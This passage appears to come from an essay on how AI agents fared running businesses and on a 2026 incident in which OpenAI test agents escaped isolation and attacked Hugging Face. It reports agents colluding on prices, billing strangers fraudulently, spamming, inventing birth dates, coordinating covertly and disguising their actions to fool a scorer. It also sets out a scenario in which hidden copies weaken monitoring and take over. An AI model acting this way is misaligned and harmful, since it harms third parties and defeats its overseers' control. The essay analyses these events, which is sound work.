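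In Project Vend, humans persuaded the AI, whereas in the AI-box trials the person playing the AI tried to persuade a human. Employees convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a colleague had won a vote, and it announced the colleague as the new chief executive. The agents were also ready to sign a contract for the future delivery of onions, which American law has banned since 1958. Futurism reported that when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* journalists try the system, an agent with $1,000 to spend bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

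Anthropic suspects that these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the failures reflect the models' inclinations more than their reasoning ability, and different training might remove them quickly.

Results in a simulated business support this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year and negotiates with suppliers who may try to take advantage of it. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* ranks models by the money they have at the end, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol has $9,619.

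The later models are also less accommodating. Andon Labs had three of them run competing vending machines in a simulation and let them email one another, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

### Real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. The San Francisco agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, though Luna had to be reminded of the policy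 it had written.

Cegłowski used the cat to argue that a mind without hands can't make anything happen. These agents got people to do physical work for them by offering wages, but Andon Labs was the workers' legal employer and guaranteed their pay. The agents were therefore using a company's money and legal standing, much as a newly hired manager does.

Neither business has done well. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local news site's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. In Stockholm, the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in the first week for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison (2026). It later ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid the problem of fresh ones spoiling. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the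 AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

Agents with fewer restrictions have done worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and ran them for 72 hours. The models earned nothing. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending so many unwanted emails, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Another model sat idle for more than 40 hours in a row, waiting on a timer it had set. The experiment cost about $2,800 in computing and $360 in other spending.

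The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results came out on 5 December 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses of their own devising, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. After 77 hours all 15 had lost money. The totals come from Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
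|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little. All three models did worse than if they had left the $1,000 in the bank, and their losses don't include the cost of computing. One of Fable's businesses sold printed funeral programmes at a day's notice. It took in $338 from two customers but lost $503, so it must have spent about $841.

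Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in a trial as short as three days, and nobody gave human beginners the same $1,000 for comparison. The best available substitute is the share of people who buy something after clicking on an advertisement. This was 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people, so the agent was worse at selling but not hopeless.

Some obstacles had nothing to do with ability. Websites ask for a date of birth, and an AI agent doesn't have one. Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to enter a false date. Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Patel's argument that power depends on authority and trust fits these cases well. A more intelligent agent would still have no legal identity, although it might be better at finding a person to sign for it, or more willing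 to lie.

### How far results lag behind skill

While the café in Stockholm was struggling to sell ten items a day, the mathematician Levent Alpöge was using Claude to find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The contrast is real but hard to measure, since no scale covers both proving theorems and running a café. Coding and freelance work are easier to compare because both have pass rates.

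Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a widely used set of tools for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, or 92%. Its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 17.9%.

It is possible to turn this gap into a rough delay. The odds of success on the index rose 27-fold in about 12.3 months. The odds that correspond to 92% are 11.6, another 16.5-fold increase from the 0.70 of November 2026. If the odds keep growing at the same rate, that will take

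$$12.3 \times \frac{\ln 16.5}{\ln 27} \approx 10.5$$

months, which would be about September 2027. Freelance projects would then be a year behind the coding tasks. But the coding tasks took the model a median of 5.4 minutes and the freelance projects took people many hours, so part of this delay reflects the length of the work and not a difference between coding and everything else.

The gap also narrowed sharply in the autumn of 2026. About ten weeks separated Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2, and Anthropic published scores for both:

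| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 2.3 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 2.6 |
| Coding (FrontierCode) | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| Coding (FrontierSWE) | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 3.4 |

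Agents improved more at freelance work than at coding. Their jump in chart reading may help explain this, because Mazeika and colleagues had found that agents failed when they could not see what was wrong with their own work. If so, the lack of one skill had held the index down, and the index rose quickly once models acquired that skill. This would be a small example of the threshold pattern in returns to intelligence.

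Running a business at a profit is further behind. Models were doing well in the vending simulation by early 2026, and real agent-run businesses were still losing money in December, so the delay is at least ten months, but its full length is not yet known. In the simulation, customers come to the machine and the agent only has to serve them well. A real shop has to attract customers first, and all 12 sales in Andon Labs' December test came from paid advertising. GPT-6 Astra led the simulation, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of the same model, sold nothing to real people.

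An agent can immediately test a program or check a proof, but it can't run a café a thousand times to see which menu sells, and customers don't come back after a bad meal. Agents should therefore also do well in fields outside mathematics and coding where feedback is quick, certain and easy to get, such as breaking into computers.

### When the isolation failed

Companies still isolate some models, mainly while testing them. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of an isolated test environment after a tester told it to try. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, the company's models got out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

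In both cases, the models escaped by exploiting software weaknesses, not because a gatekeeper let them out. Yudkowsky's protocol had deliberately excluded that route. Experiments on how well AI persuades people would therefore not have predicted what happened. Investigators found persuasion only between agents, which pressed one another to give up their own chances on the test to gather information for the group. Some did.

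The escape did not take a superintelligence either. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished behind three other models in the vending simulation. Before July, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The group resembled Karnofsky's population of cooperating copies more than Bostrom's single brilliant mind, though it was a tiny fraction of the size Karnofsky imagined.

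Sceptics used to dismiss such scenarios by saying they required magic. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls arguments about AI in which "the whole implausibility hinged on the word 'magic'", until companies achieved the same things by ordinary means. The objection has clearly failed against the claim that an AI could get out of a box, but it has more force against the claim that it could then take over, which requires many further steps.

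The agents were trying to get a good score on a test. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, was one of three outside investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Cotra had originally assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, and the effort didn't improve their scores.

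This is good evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence. A system doesn't have to value freedom or power to break out of confinement, because access to other computers is useful even for something as trivial as a test. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. One reader of Cotra's post thought "rogue agency" was the wrong term for systems that were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be a fairer account of their motives, but it doesn't change what happened to Hugging Face.

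The agents fell far short of lasting control. They obtained administrator access to some computers and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Once its security staff understood what was happening, they shut down the test runs, restricted access to the unreleased model and delayed training new ones. The agents had no income or machines of their own, so they could run only as long as OpenAI ran them. To keep running after they were discovered, they would have needed somewhere else to run and a way to pay for it. The business experiments suggest they would have struggled to earn the money honestly.

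An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the company did not connect it to the attack until 20 July. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists several other chances to discover the attack that OpenAI missed. The agents made little effort to hide from people. Some disguised their actions in the records, but they did so to fool the scorer.

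For this reason, Cotra sees the incident as much closer to disaster than the limited damage suggests. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, agents could probably keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The copies could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and later of the governments and armies that depended on its systems.

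Her estimate mainly measures changes in how the agents behaved, such as how many cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how much they deceived. It is less informative about resources, where the agents had made hardly any progress. The later steps in her account also require people to keep supplying computing power and handing over authority for months or years without noticing anything wrong. Seven weeks of unheeded warnings at OpenAI make that easier to believe than it was before July, but a company that is now looking for hidden agents is harder to deceive.

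Outsiders can't be sure how much the agents achieved. According to Jackson and Ford, the three investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read much of the material. OpenAI decided what they could see and restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which ended six days before its security system raised the alarm.
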